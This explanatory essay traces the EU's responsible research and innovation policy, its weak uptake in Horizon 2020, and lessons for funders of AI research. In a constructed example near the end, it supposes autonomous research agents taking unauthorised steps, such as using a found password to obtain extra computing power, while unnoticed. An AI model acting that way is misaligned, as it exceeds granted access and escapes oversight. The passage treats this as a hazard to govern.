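# What the European Union's responsible research and innovation programme implies for governing AI research

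## What did the European Union try to do under the name of responsible research and innovation?

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a European Union policy idea that researchers, companies, citizens and public bodies should work together to align research with society's values and needs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took up the phrase in 2011 and used it most widely in Horizon 2020, the EU's nearly €80 billion research funding programme for 2014–2020. Officials wanted RRI to apply throughout the programme, in engineering and natural science as much as in the social sciences. Evaluations later found that little of it reached the funded projects.

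### Origins

The policy grew out of a loss of trust in official science. Around the turn of the century, BSE ("mad cow disease"), foot-and-mouth disease, dioxins in poultry and the fight over genetically modified crops had each damaged its standing in Europe. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) starts the history of RRI with the European Commission's response to these crises. In 2001 the Commission published a White Paper on governance that promised closer ties between EU institutions and citizens. In the same year the EU extended the precautionary principle from environmental policy to all its other policies. Under this principle, authorities may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled.

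The Commission wanted the public to accept new technology, which it regarded as essential to European competitiveness. It also wanted critical reflection to begin early in a new field's development, and it thought that citizens in a democracy should have a say. These motives are in tension, since a funder that mainly seeks acceptance has little reason to let public debate count against a technology.

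Nanotechnology became the test case. Policymakers had concluded from the dispute over genetically modified crops that industry and governments had fixed their plans before anyone took the public's concerns seriously, and they hoped to do better with a field that was still young. The Commission paid for projects that brought members of the public together with nanoscientists to discuss ethical questions. It also issued a code of conduct, which included a contentious principle that researchers and their organisations should remain accountable for the effects of their work on society, the environment and health, for present and future generations. Owen and colleagues report that officials responsible for information technology were meanwhile coming to a similar view of their own fields, judging the usual side-studies of ethical, legal and social aspects too weak for emerging work in artificial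 intelligence, robotics and brain simulation.

On 16 May 2011 the Commission's research department opened a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation". Few of the delegates, most of them academics and science policy officials, had heard the term, and the director who welcomed them asked for their help in defining it. The Commission had named the policy before settling what it was, and more than one definition soon appeared.

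### Two ways of defining it

René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, circulated an often-cited definition of RRI in 2011. He described it as an open, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society learn to respond to one another. The process aims to make innovation and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, so that scientific and technical advances fit properly into society.

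That definition joins two aims, process legitimacy and research direction. Process legitimacy is the acceptability a decision gains from how people reached it, whatever its outcome. Research direction means which questions and technologies get money and effort. A funder can achieve either aim without the other, for example by consulting widely and then funding the same research as before. Von Schomberg wanted good process to lead to better direction, and the first RRI projects that the Commission funded started from his definition and had the same aim. Earlier EU work on science and society had mostly assessed the risks and ethics of technologies that others had chosen to develop. Supporters of RRI wanted to steer research towards problems such as climate change, health and ageing, and to involve companies, which had been conspicuously absent from the older programmes.

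Academics worked out the process side in more detail. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for responsible innovation in 2013, and a British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, adopted it as policy a year later. It has four process dimensions:

- anticipation: thinking through what a line of research might lead to, including effects that nobody intends;
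- reflexivity: researchers and institutions examining their own assumptions and commitments;
- inclusion: bringing people from outside the research community into the discussion;
- responsiveness: being able to change course in the light of what the other three bring up.

Responsiveness matters most for the direction of research. A laboratory that anticipates, reflects and consults but cannot or will not change its plans has improved only its process.

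The Commission's working definition looked quite different. It consisted of six "keys", which the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, mentioned in a speech in 2012 and which delegates to a conference in Rome endorsed in a declaration in November 2014. Meier and Byland (2020), in *A new Horizon for Society?*, an analysis for Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, go through them one by one:

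| Key | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Public engagement | Dialogue between researchers and others in society, including joint work on research agendas and results |
| Gender equality | Balance in research teams and decision-making bodies; attention to gender in the content of research |
| Science education | Teaching and communication that help citizens understand science and contribute to it |
| Open access | Free and early access to publications and research data |
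| Ethics | Research integrity, compliance with ethical principles and law, acceptability to society |
| Governance | Changes in research institutions that support the other five keys |

The keys only partly overlap with the process dimensions. Public engagement is close to inclusion, and the ethics key leaves some room for reflexivity, but anticipation and responsiveness have no keys of their own. Early academic writers on the subject said little about science education and discussed inclusion without singling out gender. They favoured opening research up to society, which is broader than free access to journal articles. Owen and colleagues recall that academics "scratched their heads" over the list of keys.

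The keys had an administrative origin. They matched existing lines of action and topics in the work programme of Science in Society, the Commission's earlier scheme for this kind of research, and reusing them gave continuity to the scheme and its staff. Governance was later dropped from the working list because it seemed too hard to build into a work programme, which is why some accounts list five keys. Owen and his co-authors describe themselves as early advocates of RRI and regret what became of it, so their account is hardly neutral. But the record of the earlier programmes supports them on the origin of the keys, since dialogue with the public and the position of women in science were both on the Commission's agenda from 2002, nine years before the Brussels workshop.

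The list had practical merits, since researchers recognised the items on it and officials could measure them. It also fitted the level of ambition the Commission had chosen. In 2013, ahead of the budget decisions for Horizon 2020, the Commission had set out four options for RRI, from carrying on as before to a legally binding initiative, and chose the second most modest, "improved business as usual". This account of how RRI was narrowed to keys does not settle whether the narrowing helps to explain the policy's weak influence on research.

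### What Horizon 2020 put in place

Horizon 2020 was the first EU research programme to name RRI in its founding law. Article 14 of the regulation made it a cross-cutting issue, a goal that every part of a funding programme should pursue but that has no budget or programme line of its own. On paper, even a consortium working purely on technology had to consider matters such as public engagement and ethical acceptability. In practice, applicants had to explain how they would address RRI when the call for proposals referred to it. According to Meier and Byland, six of the 22 thematic work programmes for 2014–15 mentioned RRI explicitly, and 16 of 22 did in the next round.

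In addition to this general duty, the EU funded a dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, with a budget of €462 million, about 0.6 per cent of Horizon 2020's €80 billion. It paid for research on RRI itself and for attempts to change how universities and funding bodies work, for instance by setting up a permanent ethics committee. By 2020 it had supported about 150 RRI projects. Meier and Byland put the budgets of its predecessors at €80 million for the action plan of 2002–2006 and €330 million for the programme of 2007–2013. The Commission earmarked a further €0.5 billion for RRI within the parts of Horizon 2020 that dealt with industry and with societal challenges. Together the two sums came to a little over 1 per cent of the Horizon 2020 budget, a small share for a policy that was supposed to apply to all of it.

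The EU could use four tools to put the idea into practice. Funding conditionality makes a grant, or access to public computing, depend on meeting stated requirements. Its main form in the EU is ethics appraisal, the compulsory ethics check of research grant proposals. Embedded ethics places ethicists or social scientists in a research team during the work. Public engagement brings citizens and civil society organisations into discussions of what researchers should study and how. Monitoring by indicators measures the policy's uptake, for example by the percentage of projects in which citizens or civil society groups helped shape the research.

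### From Horizon Europe to the 2028–2034 proposal

Political support for RRI weakened well before Horizon 2020 ended. Carlos Moedas, who became research commissioner in the programme's early years, preferred to speak of "open science", and in June 2019 the Commission merged the unit in charge of Science with and for Society with the one for open access. Horizon Europe, the successor programme for 2021–2027, has no dedicated part for RRI, but the law that implements it lists "promoting responsible research and innovation, taking into account the precautionary principle" as an operational objective. A recital, which is a non-binding introductory clause, adds that citizens and civil society organisations should help design research agendas. Open science fared better under Horizon Europe, where, as Owen and colleagues point out, assessors consider open science practices when they judge a proposal's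 excellence, so an applicant who neglects them can lose marks.

On 16 July 2025 the Commission published its proposal for the next programme, again called Horizon Europe, which is to run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion. The proposal left RRI out of the operational objectives. Von Schomberg and Böschen (2025), in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation*, reported the omission that December and found nothing close to a replacement in the new list. They objected in particular to the Commission's reference to innovation that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". In their view, RRI was a way of finding out, with the people concerned, whether an innovation deserved acceptance, and never a means of winning people over. They warn that campaigns for acceptance more often provoke resistance. Von Schomberg is defending his own idea, but the legislative texts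 of 2026 confirm the omission.

The package consists of two laws. The first is a regulation that sets the programme's general aims and structure, and it must be agreed by Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The second is a decision that contains the operational objectives, which the Council adopts alone after consulting Parliament. The Council reached a partial position on both laws on 26 June 2026, as ERA-LEARN reported in *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*. The draft decision in the Council's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) has ten operational objectives, which include excellent science, researchers' careers, support for start-ups and open science, but not RRI.

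In his *Draft report on the proposal for a Council decision*, René Repasi (2026), the member of Parliament responsible for the decision, proposed adding objectives on equality and on gender and strengthening the one on open science. He also asked for systematic participation of the social sciences and humanities, but did not propose to restore RRI. The Council wrote gender equality "by default" into the programme's general principles, according to the cover note to its *Horizon Europe Package*. Two of RRI's old keys, open access and gender equality, therefore have backing in both institutions, but as separate goals rather than as parts of RRI.

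Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026. It asked for a budget of €200 billion and a council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*. The experts would advise on priorities and how to divide the money, and help draft calls for proposals. This would give civil society a say in the direction of research, but through appointed experts rather than the broad involvement of citizens that RRI's supporters had in mind. The full Parliament approved the mandate for negotiations later in November, which Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri* distinguishes from final approval of the programme or its budget. If governments settle the EU's overall budget by the end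 of 2026, the laws could pass in 2027 and funding could start in January 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules*. The negotiators could still bring RRI back, but restoring it as an operational objective would need the Council's consent because Parliament has only a consultative role on the decision.

### Public funders and companies

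Lessons from this history might apply to AI research in two quite different settings. The first is public funding, which closely resembles Horizon 2020. A ministry or research council chooses the topics of its calls, decides before the work begins which proposals to support, and can attach conditions to a grant or to time on a publicly owned supercomputer. Applicants have a reason to comply because they want the money.

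When a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) pays for its own research, it submits no proposal for an ethics panel to appraise, and a public funder has no grant to withhold. The company can still hire ethicists, consult the public or publish indicators. It does so because its managers choose to, or because a law, an investor or a customer requires it. What happens when the advice is unwelcome depends on the reason.

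## How much of it reached the research that was funded?

Little of the programme reached the research that was funded. Most officials who wrote the calls for proposals did little with RRI, and in most parts of Horizon 2020 it did not affect how reviewers scored applications.

### The main evaluation

The fullest evidence comes from *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, which Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues published in *Science* in July 2020. They belonged to NewHoRRIzon, an EU-funded project to promote RRI in Horizon 2020, and examined all 19 thematic parts of the programme.

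They first searched the official documents of each part for the six keys, across all three funding rounds (2014–15, 2016–17 and 2018–20). These documents ranged from general policy statements to individual calls, proposal forms and evaluation criteria. The researchers then interviewed 257 people from seven groups with a stake in the programme. Finally, they used text-mining software on the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then listed in the EU's public database. Each project received a score for each key, based on how often that key's 10 to 12 keywords appeared. The team wrote a report on each of the 19 parts and used these reports to judge how far the policy had got.

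RRI was well established in the programme's law and the general descriptions of its parts. It was less prominent in the calls and largely absent from the criteria for scoring proposals. It was somewhat better established in the parts devoted to societal challenges than in the rest. Even when people used the term in documents or interviews, they often showed little understanding of it, and Novitzky and colleagues call it an "empty signifier", a phrase that people repeat without meaning much by it. In *Needed* (2020), a commentary on the results, Novitzky describes societal values and ethics as nearly absent from the projects' objectives.

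The article also counts more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI, with a total of €1.88 billion in funding. This measure is broader than the sums the Commission had set aside for the policy, but the total is still little more than 2 per cent of the Horizon 2020 budget.

A survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants points the same way, since the vast majority were not familiar with the concept. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible Research and Innovation* (Bührer and Lindner, 2018) says the survey's main purpose was to find out whether practising RRI brings economic, scientific, social or democratic benefits. Researchers can do part of what the policy asks for without knowing the term, as a biologist does when she publishes in open journals and talks to patient groups. Novitzky and colleagues say plainly that the survey does not show researchers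 to be irresponsible. But applicants who have never come across the concept can hardly explain in a proposal how they will address it.

The keyword scores are the weakest part of this evidence. A project's objectives summarise what the team wants to find out or build, so a team may consult the public or share its data without mentioning either there, and its score will then be too low. Another team may score too high because it uses a word such as "governance" for reasons unrelated to RRI. The documents are more reliable because we can check directly whether a scoring criterion is listed.

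The design also limits what anyone can conclude about causes. The researchers assessed the programme only once, while it was still running, so they could not track changes over time, and they say a longer study could better explain the result. Their project promotes RRI, so they also had an interest in finding that RRI needs more promotion. Nevertheless, Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) note in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* that the Commission's internal evaluations of 2017 and 2020 reached a similar conclusion.

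### Eight parts of the programme compared

Tabarés and colleagues looked more closely at eight of the 19 parts, using policy documents and 112 interviews. Their material comes from the same NewHoRRIzon project as the *Science* article, so it adds detail but is not an independent check.

| Part of Horizon 2020 | Budget | How far RRI got |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council (topics chosen by scientists) | €13.0bn | Absent from programme documents, calls and scoring criteria |
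| Industrial technologies | €13.0bn | Some elements in projects; not a scoring criterion |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (training and mobility of researchers) | €6.1bn | In the work programme from 2016, partly in calls and projects; RRI as such not a scoring criterion |
| Food and agriculture | €3.7bn | Present at every level, including the scoring criteria |
| Climate and environment | €3.0bn | In the work programme and in some calls and projects; not a scoring criterion |
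| Security | €1.7bn | In the later work programmes, thinly in calls and projects; not a scoring criterion |
| Nuclear research (Euratom, 2014–18) | €1.6bn | Absent, apart from standard ethics requirements |
| Widening participation (countries with weaker research systems) | €0.9bn | A general statement in the work programme from 2016 |

The widening programme's work programme included a statement that it was in line with RRI, and the statement listed most of the keys, but it had no effect on the calls. Meier and Byland's count of the work programmes that named RRI therefore overstates the policy's reach.

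Food and agriculture was the only part in which RRI clearly reached the scoring criteria, and it received about 9 per cent of the €43 billion that went to the eight parts. Tabarés and colleagues rank the environment programme beside food in their conclusion but not in their overview. The Commission's policy had little to do with RRI's success in food, because the programme already favoured projects that brought farmers, companies and other affected groups together with scientists, and would probably have done so without RRI. When one researcher tried to introduce RRI by name, colleagues reacted as if they were being accused of having acted irresponsibly until then.

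Elsewhere, people interpreted the keys to suit what they were already doing. In security research, "citizens" meant practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. Applicants for Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants mostly understood public engagement as telling the public about their work. Reviewers for the same grants had instructions to leave ethical issues aside because a separate ethics appraisal dealt with them.

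At the European Research Council, where scientific excellence is the only criterion, one interviewee objected that RRI would take up space in an application that applicants could use to show how excellent their research was. Under that criterion, applicants had good reason to use the space for excellence instead.

### How the policy got lost

New norms tend to take hold in an organisation in stages. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020) describes a path from small local experiments to shared routines, standards and rules. Scholars of organisational change call the last stage "deep institutionalisation", when a norm has become part of everyday practice and incentives and is hard to reverse. Horizon 2020 tried to reach that stage without going through the earlier ones.

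The Commission introduced RRI in all 19 parts of Horizon 2020 at once, without first trying the whole package in a few calls, where officials could have learned what wording applicants understood or what a reviewer could reasonably judge. The parts differed greatly in their aims and in the kinds of researchers they funded, yet all received the same general instruction. The official evaluation of the preceding EU research programme concluded that it was too early to make RRI a guiding principle throughout Horizon 2020. It also expressed doubt that cross-cutting issues in general reached calls and proposal forms.

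Science with and for Society, the dedicated programme, paid for projects to develop methods and guidance for RRI, but most of the calls these projects were meant to improve had closed before the results were available. Tabarés and colleagues found that people working in other parts of Horizon 2020 often did not know of the guidance or did not use it. In several of these parts, most national contact points (each country's advisers for applicants) had not heard of RRI, so a researcher who asked them for help with it was unlikely to get any.

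The officials in charge of individual parts of the funding programme had their own goals, such as scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness or technology close to the market. RRI's promoters had given them little reason to see it as part of their job and little freedom to adapt it to their field. Most kept writing work programmes and calls around their existing goals. The EU agency that managed many of the grants later observed that only a few cross-cutting issues had made it consistently through the work programmes and calls into the proposal form and the evaluation criteria.

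Applicants saw only the end of this chain: a call, a form with a page limit, and a list of criteria. By that point, RRI had usually been reduced to a phrase or left out.

### The exception of gender equality

Gender equality did much better than the other five keys. The EU had been promoting it in its research programmes for about 20 years when Horizon 2020 began, so officials had had time to find out what worked. The Horizon 2020 proposal form also put gender, unlike other cross-cutting issues, in the section on excellence, so applicants had to address it in the part of the proposal that researchers care about most.

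The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions stressed gender equality in practically every call, and more than 40 per cent of the researchers they supported were women. Tabarés and colleagues tentatively suggest that the emphasis on gender equality may explain this share. However, they give no earlier figure, and the share of women among young researchers could have been rising anyway.

The success was also rather shallow. Including gender equality in the proposal form made applicants consider it, though not always carefully. In several parts of the programme, researchers took it to mean a balanced team and gave less thought to whether gender mattered to the content of their research. Interviewees from the industrial programme admitted that in practice it often meant doing the bare minimum.

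Gender equality had both the form and 20 years of practice behind it, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison does make it harder to blame RRI's failure on researchers' hostility to social goals in general, because the same researchers, in the same programme, responded to a social goal when they were asked for it on the form in terms they recognised.

### A repair from below

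NewHoRRIzon's remedy was a set of 19 "Social Labs", one for each part of Horizon 2020. A lab consisted of three workshops over two years, with online contact in between. Each brought together some 15 to 25 people involved in that part of the programme, such as researchers, staff of funding bodies and national contact points, many of whom seldom met otherwise. The organisers began by asking participants what responsibility meant in their own work and what stood in its way, rather than starting from the six keys. The participants then designed small "pilot actions" to change something in their own surroundings.

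The discussions confirmed that the Commission's version of RRI was too narrow for many participants and did not fit the institutions in which they worked. They also let participants compare obstacles across organisations. The labs' effect on research is unknown. The organisers of three labs, writing about their own work, considered it too early to judge. Participants had volunteered, so they were probably more sympathetic to RRI than their colleagues were. The labs could not rewrite a call or a proposal form, and they had no permanent staff to continue the work when the project's money ran out. Preparations for the labs followed a review of the programme at the end of 2017, just before its final funding round. The Commission therefore funded these experiments, which might have guided the roll-out, only after the roll-out was well under way.

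### Funders that tried it out first

Research councils in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands took a more sensible approach, each experimenting with the idea before applying it more widely. They also combined requirements for researchers with practical guidance on how to meet them. The Dutch Research Council runs a funding scheme and a platform for responsible innovation, and the Research Council of Norway has set up a hub within its digital life initiative to support researchers in it. Most of what is known about these two councils concerns the arrangements they made. For the British council, Owen and colleagues also counted how applicants responded.

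The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) began in 2009 by requiring applicants to one nanoscience funding call to reflect on the wider social, health and environmental risks of their work. It drew on that pilot and two public dialogues when it commissioned a general framework, and it tested the emerging ideas on decisions about a contentious climate-engineering project. The policy followed in autumn 2013, although some accounts date its adoption to the next year. It restates the four process dimensions as "anticipate, reflect, engage, act". EPSRC expects researchers to consider the wider effects of their work, talk to the public where appropriate, and tell the council about any concerns that arise, but it leaves the method to them and their universities.

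The results were modest. Owen and colleagues searched 299 call documents from 2013 to 2017 and found that 19 per cent mentioned responsible innovation. The share rose from 5 per cent in 2013 to about a third from 2015, but much of the rise came from a standard paragraph that staff had added to the call template. Only two calls tied responsible innovation to the evaluation of proposals. A member of EPSRC's staff said that research quality always came first and that the council was unlikely to ask a social scientist to review such a small element.

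In every year, fewer than 1.5 per cent of all proposals referred to responsible innovation. Of the funded projects that did, 81 per cent by value were in quantum technology, doctoral training centres and synthetic biology, where the calls had required or strongly encouraged it. In the standard competition, where researchers choose their own topics, the council received eight such proposals between 2009 and 2017 and funded two.

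Some of the areas EPSRC had chosen were ones it considered sensitive, and researchers there might have raised these questions without a prompt. The doctoral centres are a better test because they covered a wide range of subjects. In 2013 the council encouraged them to teach responsible innovation but did not count it in the assessment. Three years later it asked 115 centres what they had done. Only about four (3.5 per cent) described specific training along the lines of the framework, and another 13 per cent mentioned responsible innovation vaguely or as something they hoped to do.

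These figures have limits too. The centres had 100 words for their replies, and a search for set phrases misses people who do the work under another name. But two of the study's authors had helped create EPSRC's framework and had no obvious motive to make its reception look worse than it was.

The council then changed its approach, and its 2018 call for doctoral centres required them to train every student in responsible innovation and to show that they had committed resources to it. Owen and colleagues finished too early to measure the effect, but the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* still describes the training as mandatory. Applications to UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body that includes EPSRC, now also receive a score for ethics and responsible research, according to the University of Reading's staff guide, *Ethics and Responsible Research*.

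### A rule for funders of AI research

The British and European experience suggests that new demands from any public funder of AI research will reach applicants only if they are in the call text and the scoring criteria. This applies less to things that researchers already do for other reasons. In the 2016 review of EPSRC's doctoral centres, 91 per cent reported some activity related to ethics, although the council had not made this a condition of funding. Universities were already familiar with ethics, but not with the framework for responsible innovation.

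If a ministry wants applicants for machine-learning grants to think about how others might misuse their models, saying so in its AI strategy will achieve little. It has to ask about misuse in the call, leave room for an answer on the form, and count the answer towards the score. Novitzky argues for mandatory requirements of this kind and would extend them to the assessment of a project's results. The panel also needs a member who can tell a good answer from a stock paragraph, which EPSRC's reviewers often could not be expected to do. Tabarés and colleagues also favour specific criteria, but they concede that applicants may treat them as boxes to tick, and they recommend guidance and monitoring as well. The ministry could try its question in one or two calls first and revise it based on the answers before adding it to every form.

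## Why did attention to process have so little hold on the direction or the risks of research?

If the Commission had done all this from the start, so that every Horizon 2020 call included questions about RRI and every panel scored the answers, more teams would have talked to the public, shared their data and balanced their membership. But the programme would probably still have funded much the same research and dangers would have been much the same. Officials had usually fixed the topic before a team wrote its proposal, and the six keys neither required anyone to look for a hazard nor gave anyone the power to stop work because of one.

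### Process, direction and risk

RRI's supporters wanted research to follow a legitimate process, take a better direction, and do less harm. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, whether from the research itself or from what others later do with the results.

Biofuels show how a broad process and a worthy goal can still end in harm. *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (Blok and Lemmens, 2015) describes how many interested groups took part in developing them. The fuels looked promising because they were renewable, locally produced and less polluting. Then demand grew, farmers switched to growing crops for fuel, and food prices rose, which hurt people in developing countries most. The paper does not say who took part in the discussions. Even if these people were included, as a defender of RRI could argue they should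 have been, they would have had to predict the price rise to object to it, and no funder can invite everyone whom a change in world food prices might affect.

Governments can also control the risks of research without setting its direction. Von Schomberg points out in *Why Responsible Innovation* (2019) that governments check the safety, quality and efficacy of new products before allowing them on the market, but leave it to the market to decide their benefits. A medicines regulator can therefore keep a dangerous drug away from patients without consulting the public or taking a view on which diseases companies should study.

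The reverse case is a technology that is safe but unwelcome. De Saille (2015), in *Innovating innovation policy*, gives the example of genetically modified crops with sterile seeds. Even if the crops carried no risk, subsistence farmers who now save seed from each harvest would have to find cash to buy it every year. A safety test would not reveal that objection, because the objection is about whom the research is meant to serve.

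### How the Commission lost the goal of steering

Owen and colleagues describe the early supporters' plan to steer research towards society's problems as a move "from risk governance to innovation governance". Horizon 2020 included six broad societal challenges, so politicians had set a direction of a kind, but the programme gave little support to joint efforts to decide how to pursue them. Instead, it gave applicants the keys, most of which a team developing a new battery could satisfy whichever battery it chose.

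De Saille traces the narrowing to the beginning of RRI. She collected 123 policy documents, mostly written or funded by the Commission, and closely read the five that had shaped RRI. At the Brussels workshop of May 2011, participants suggested aims such as stewardship and "thinking for the whole of mankind 200 years ahead", but these lost in a vote to market uptake and technological progress. The 2012 work programme for Science in Society still used von Schomberg's definition of RRI. A year later the Commission had a new definition, wanted RRI to help create a favourable environment for investment, and described RRI itself as a growing niche market.

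De Saille attributes the shift to pressure for immediate economic growth during the euro crisis. Her documents are better evidence of the change in wording than of its cause, but the timing is consistent with her explanation.

The decision about how far to take RRI came in the same period. *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), a report by outside experts, set out four options for the Commission. One of them, "improved business as usual", meant adding dedicated funding for RRI, according to a summary by the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that works on responsible innovation. The next step up, short of a binding law, was voluntary coordination with the member states.

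The experts favoured voluntary, flexible coordination and did not ask for more legislation, as the UK Research Integrity Office noted in *European Commission report on responsible research and innovation*. The Commission thus settled for less than its own advisers had recommended. De Saille infers from what followed that it chose "improved business as usual", and writes only that this option "appears to best describe" the approach in Horizon 2020. Owen and colleagues cite her but report the choice as a fact. Her inference is a good one, since the Commission went on to do what the option described.

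A binding law would not necessarily have steered research any better. If it had made the six keys compulsory, more teams would have reported on them. To affect direction, the law would also have had to specify who could change a topic and on what grounds. To reduce risk, it would have had to name the hazards that call for limits. The experts worried instead that society might reject the results of research, which would waste resources and hold back technology, according to Research Professional News' *Governance must facilitate responsible research, urges report* (2013). A funder with that worry will look for research that the public might reject, which is not always the research most likely to hurt someone.

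### Reflection after the topic was fixed

RRI usually reached a project, if at all, after the funding call had set the topic. A team funded to build a sensor for border control could ask travellers about privacy and adjust the sensor. If the team concluded that the money would be better spent on something else, it could only give up the grant.

Experience in Flanders suggests that reflection inside a laboratory has little influence on larger choices, even when it is meant to. NanoSoc, a project that began in 2006, brought nanotechnology researchers from two institutes together with interest groups and citizens to discuss which developments were likely and which were desirable. The social scientists in charge hoped to build the answers into the institutes' research strategies. Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, concludes that the project had no tangible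 effect on strategic decisions at either institute, although some of the scientists were enthusiastic throughout. Nobody did a formal follow-up study, so slower effects on individual researchers may have gone unnoticed, but the organisers regarded the lack of institutional effect as a shortcoming. Van Oudheusden attributes it partly to their focus on laboratory scientists, when other people made the larger decisions.

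The EU's information technology programme similarly funded projects on responsible innovation alongside its main technical projects. Owen and colleagues found that these companion projects did not create a lasting culture of RRI. The engineers could carry on with their own work while other people studied responsibility in separate projects.

*Implementing Responsible Innovation*, a study of a British research hub, offers a reason why so much effort went into single projects. Researchers can most easily try something out and observe the result within a project. The hub went further than Horizon 2020 by requiring anyone who applied for its internal funding to complete a section on responsible innovation. But the projects in the study lasted only 12 months, which left little time to change course. The researchers who did the study belonged to the hub and wanted to strengthen responsible innovation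 there, so they were not neutral. They argue for more attention to research programmes, which sit between the single project and the university. Their argument also makes sense for the direction of research, because the people who run a programme choose among projects and can still turn one down.

### No hazard, no limit and no power to stop

None of the six keys identified a particular danger, set a limit on acceptable risk, or specified who could halt a project. De Saille takes up a suggestion from Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe's *Responsible research and innovation* (2012) for a seventh key, "responsive action", which would have covered when and how someone could decide to change or stop a line of research. The Commission did not adopt it, although funders have in some cases stopped or redirected work by other means.

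The omission left room for very different ideas of what responsibility required. De Saille also describes a 2007 Dutch workshop on nanotechnology where some participants thought responsible innovation meant bringing products successfully to market, as a proper use of public money. Others thought it included ending work that was too risky, even if it might be highly profitable. Both groups could have claimed to be practising RRI under the keys.

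The EU's earlier code of conduct for nanotechnology had gone to the other extreme. It stated that researchers should remain accountable for effects on present and future generations, without specifying what they should do differently. Blok and Lemmens object that this principle either exposes researchers to blame for harms nobody could have predicted or has no consequences and is an "empty play of words".

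### Rewards for excellence and growth

Researchers' careers depend on publications and grants, and the EU wanted excellent science and economic growth from the research it funded. Blok (2023), in *Putting Responsible Research and Innovation into Practice*, describes a structural tension between these goals and RRI. Owen and colleagues accept that RRI has largely failed to address how universities reward their staff.

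The tension is sharpest when reflection reveals problems with a project. A chemist who spends six months on public dialogue and then drops a promising experiment has fewer papers than a rival who did neither. The Commission asked people to look for evidence against their own projects but offered them little in return for finding it. Companies also have an incentive to claim benefits for a product before they can justify the claim because, as Blok and Lemmens note, such claims help to attract investment and public support.

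### Harms that no single project can see

Some harms arise only when many people adopt a technology. Single-cup coffee machines, de Saille's example, use coffee economically, which matters because coffee takes a lot of water to grow. But their worldwide popularity has produced enormous quantities of cups that nobody can recycle. Similarly, gains in energy efficiency can raise total energy use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. A review of a single project to make a machine more efficient would find nothing wrong with it.

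Other harms come after the grant has ended, when the team has published its results and has no money left to follow how others use them. David Collingridge, an analyst of technology policy, pointed out in the early 1980s that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. De Saille observes that policymakers are also reluctant to interfere with established technologies in which industry has invested heavily, even when problems have begun to appear.

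A project team is badly placed to deal with either kind of harm. A funder can at least compare all the projects it supports, and a regulator can act after publication.

### A constructed example

In an invented case, three universities and a software company apply for €4 million under a call for "AI that speeds up scientific discovery". They propose to build AI research agents, programs that read the literature, write and run code, and choose the next experiment with little human supervision. As a first test, the agents will try to improve other machine-learning models, because results come back within hours. The team takes RRI seriously and addresses every key.

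| Key | What the team promises |
|---|---|
| Public engagement | A citizens' panel will choose whether the agents work on cancer or on batteries after the first test |
| Gender equality | A balanced team, and a check for gaps in medical data on women |
| Science education | School visits and a free online course |
| Open access | Papers, code and the finished agents, free for anyone to download |
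| Ethics | Informed consent from the panel, data protection, and rules on crediting text written by AI |
| Governance | An advisory board that meets twice a year |

A reviewer scoring the six keys would have to give this proposal high marks. Its main hazard is that an agent able to run code and reach the internet could take steps nobody authorised, such as using a password it found to get more computing power. With so little supervision, the team might not notice for days. The table does not require the team to describe this possibility, test for it or set a limit. Open access adds to the danger because anyone could download the agents and remove any restrictions the team had built in.

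The citizens' panel has real influence only over the choice between cancer and batteries. The call had already committed public money to automating research, and the first test, on AI itself, will take place before the panel's choice has any effect.

A conscientious team could mention the hazard under ethics, which includes acceptability to society. But doing so would give reviewers a reason to prefer a competitor, and a team that left the hazard out would lose nothing unless the separate ethics appraisal caught the omission. The four process dimensions would work better than the keys, because anticipation at least involves asking what the agents might do, but the team would still be judging its own work. A more useful form would require the team to state what the agents can do without a person's approval, what tests they must pass before they get internet access, and who outside the team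 can shut the experiment down.

### A sound idea, poorly delivered?

Many people who have studied RRI blame the way the Commission carried it out. Novitzky and colleagues say the EU promotes the policy in principle "but implementation leaves much to be desired", and propose ways to strengthen it. Owen and colleagues think most of the original ambition remains necessary. They add that von Schomberg left the responsible department in 2012, that others soon followed, and that the remaining staff had too little support to take the policy much beyond the keys. In Blok's volume, Griessler and colleagues describe RRI's legal basis, funding and institutions as fragile, as well as its concept.

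These accounts are right that the Commission never tried the original idea on any scale, so the failure of the keys does not refute it. But the idea was incomplete. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe had themselves warned in 2012 that the definition, practice and policy motivation of responsible innovation were unclear. Under von Schomberg's definition, innovators and other members of society should respond to one another, but the definition does not specify who decides when a company wants to continue and its neighbours want it to stop. Better delivery would have brought more teams to such disagreements, but they still would not have known how to resolve them.

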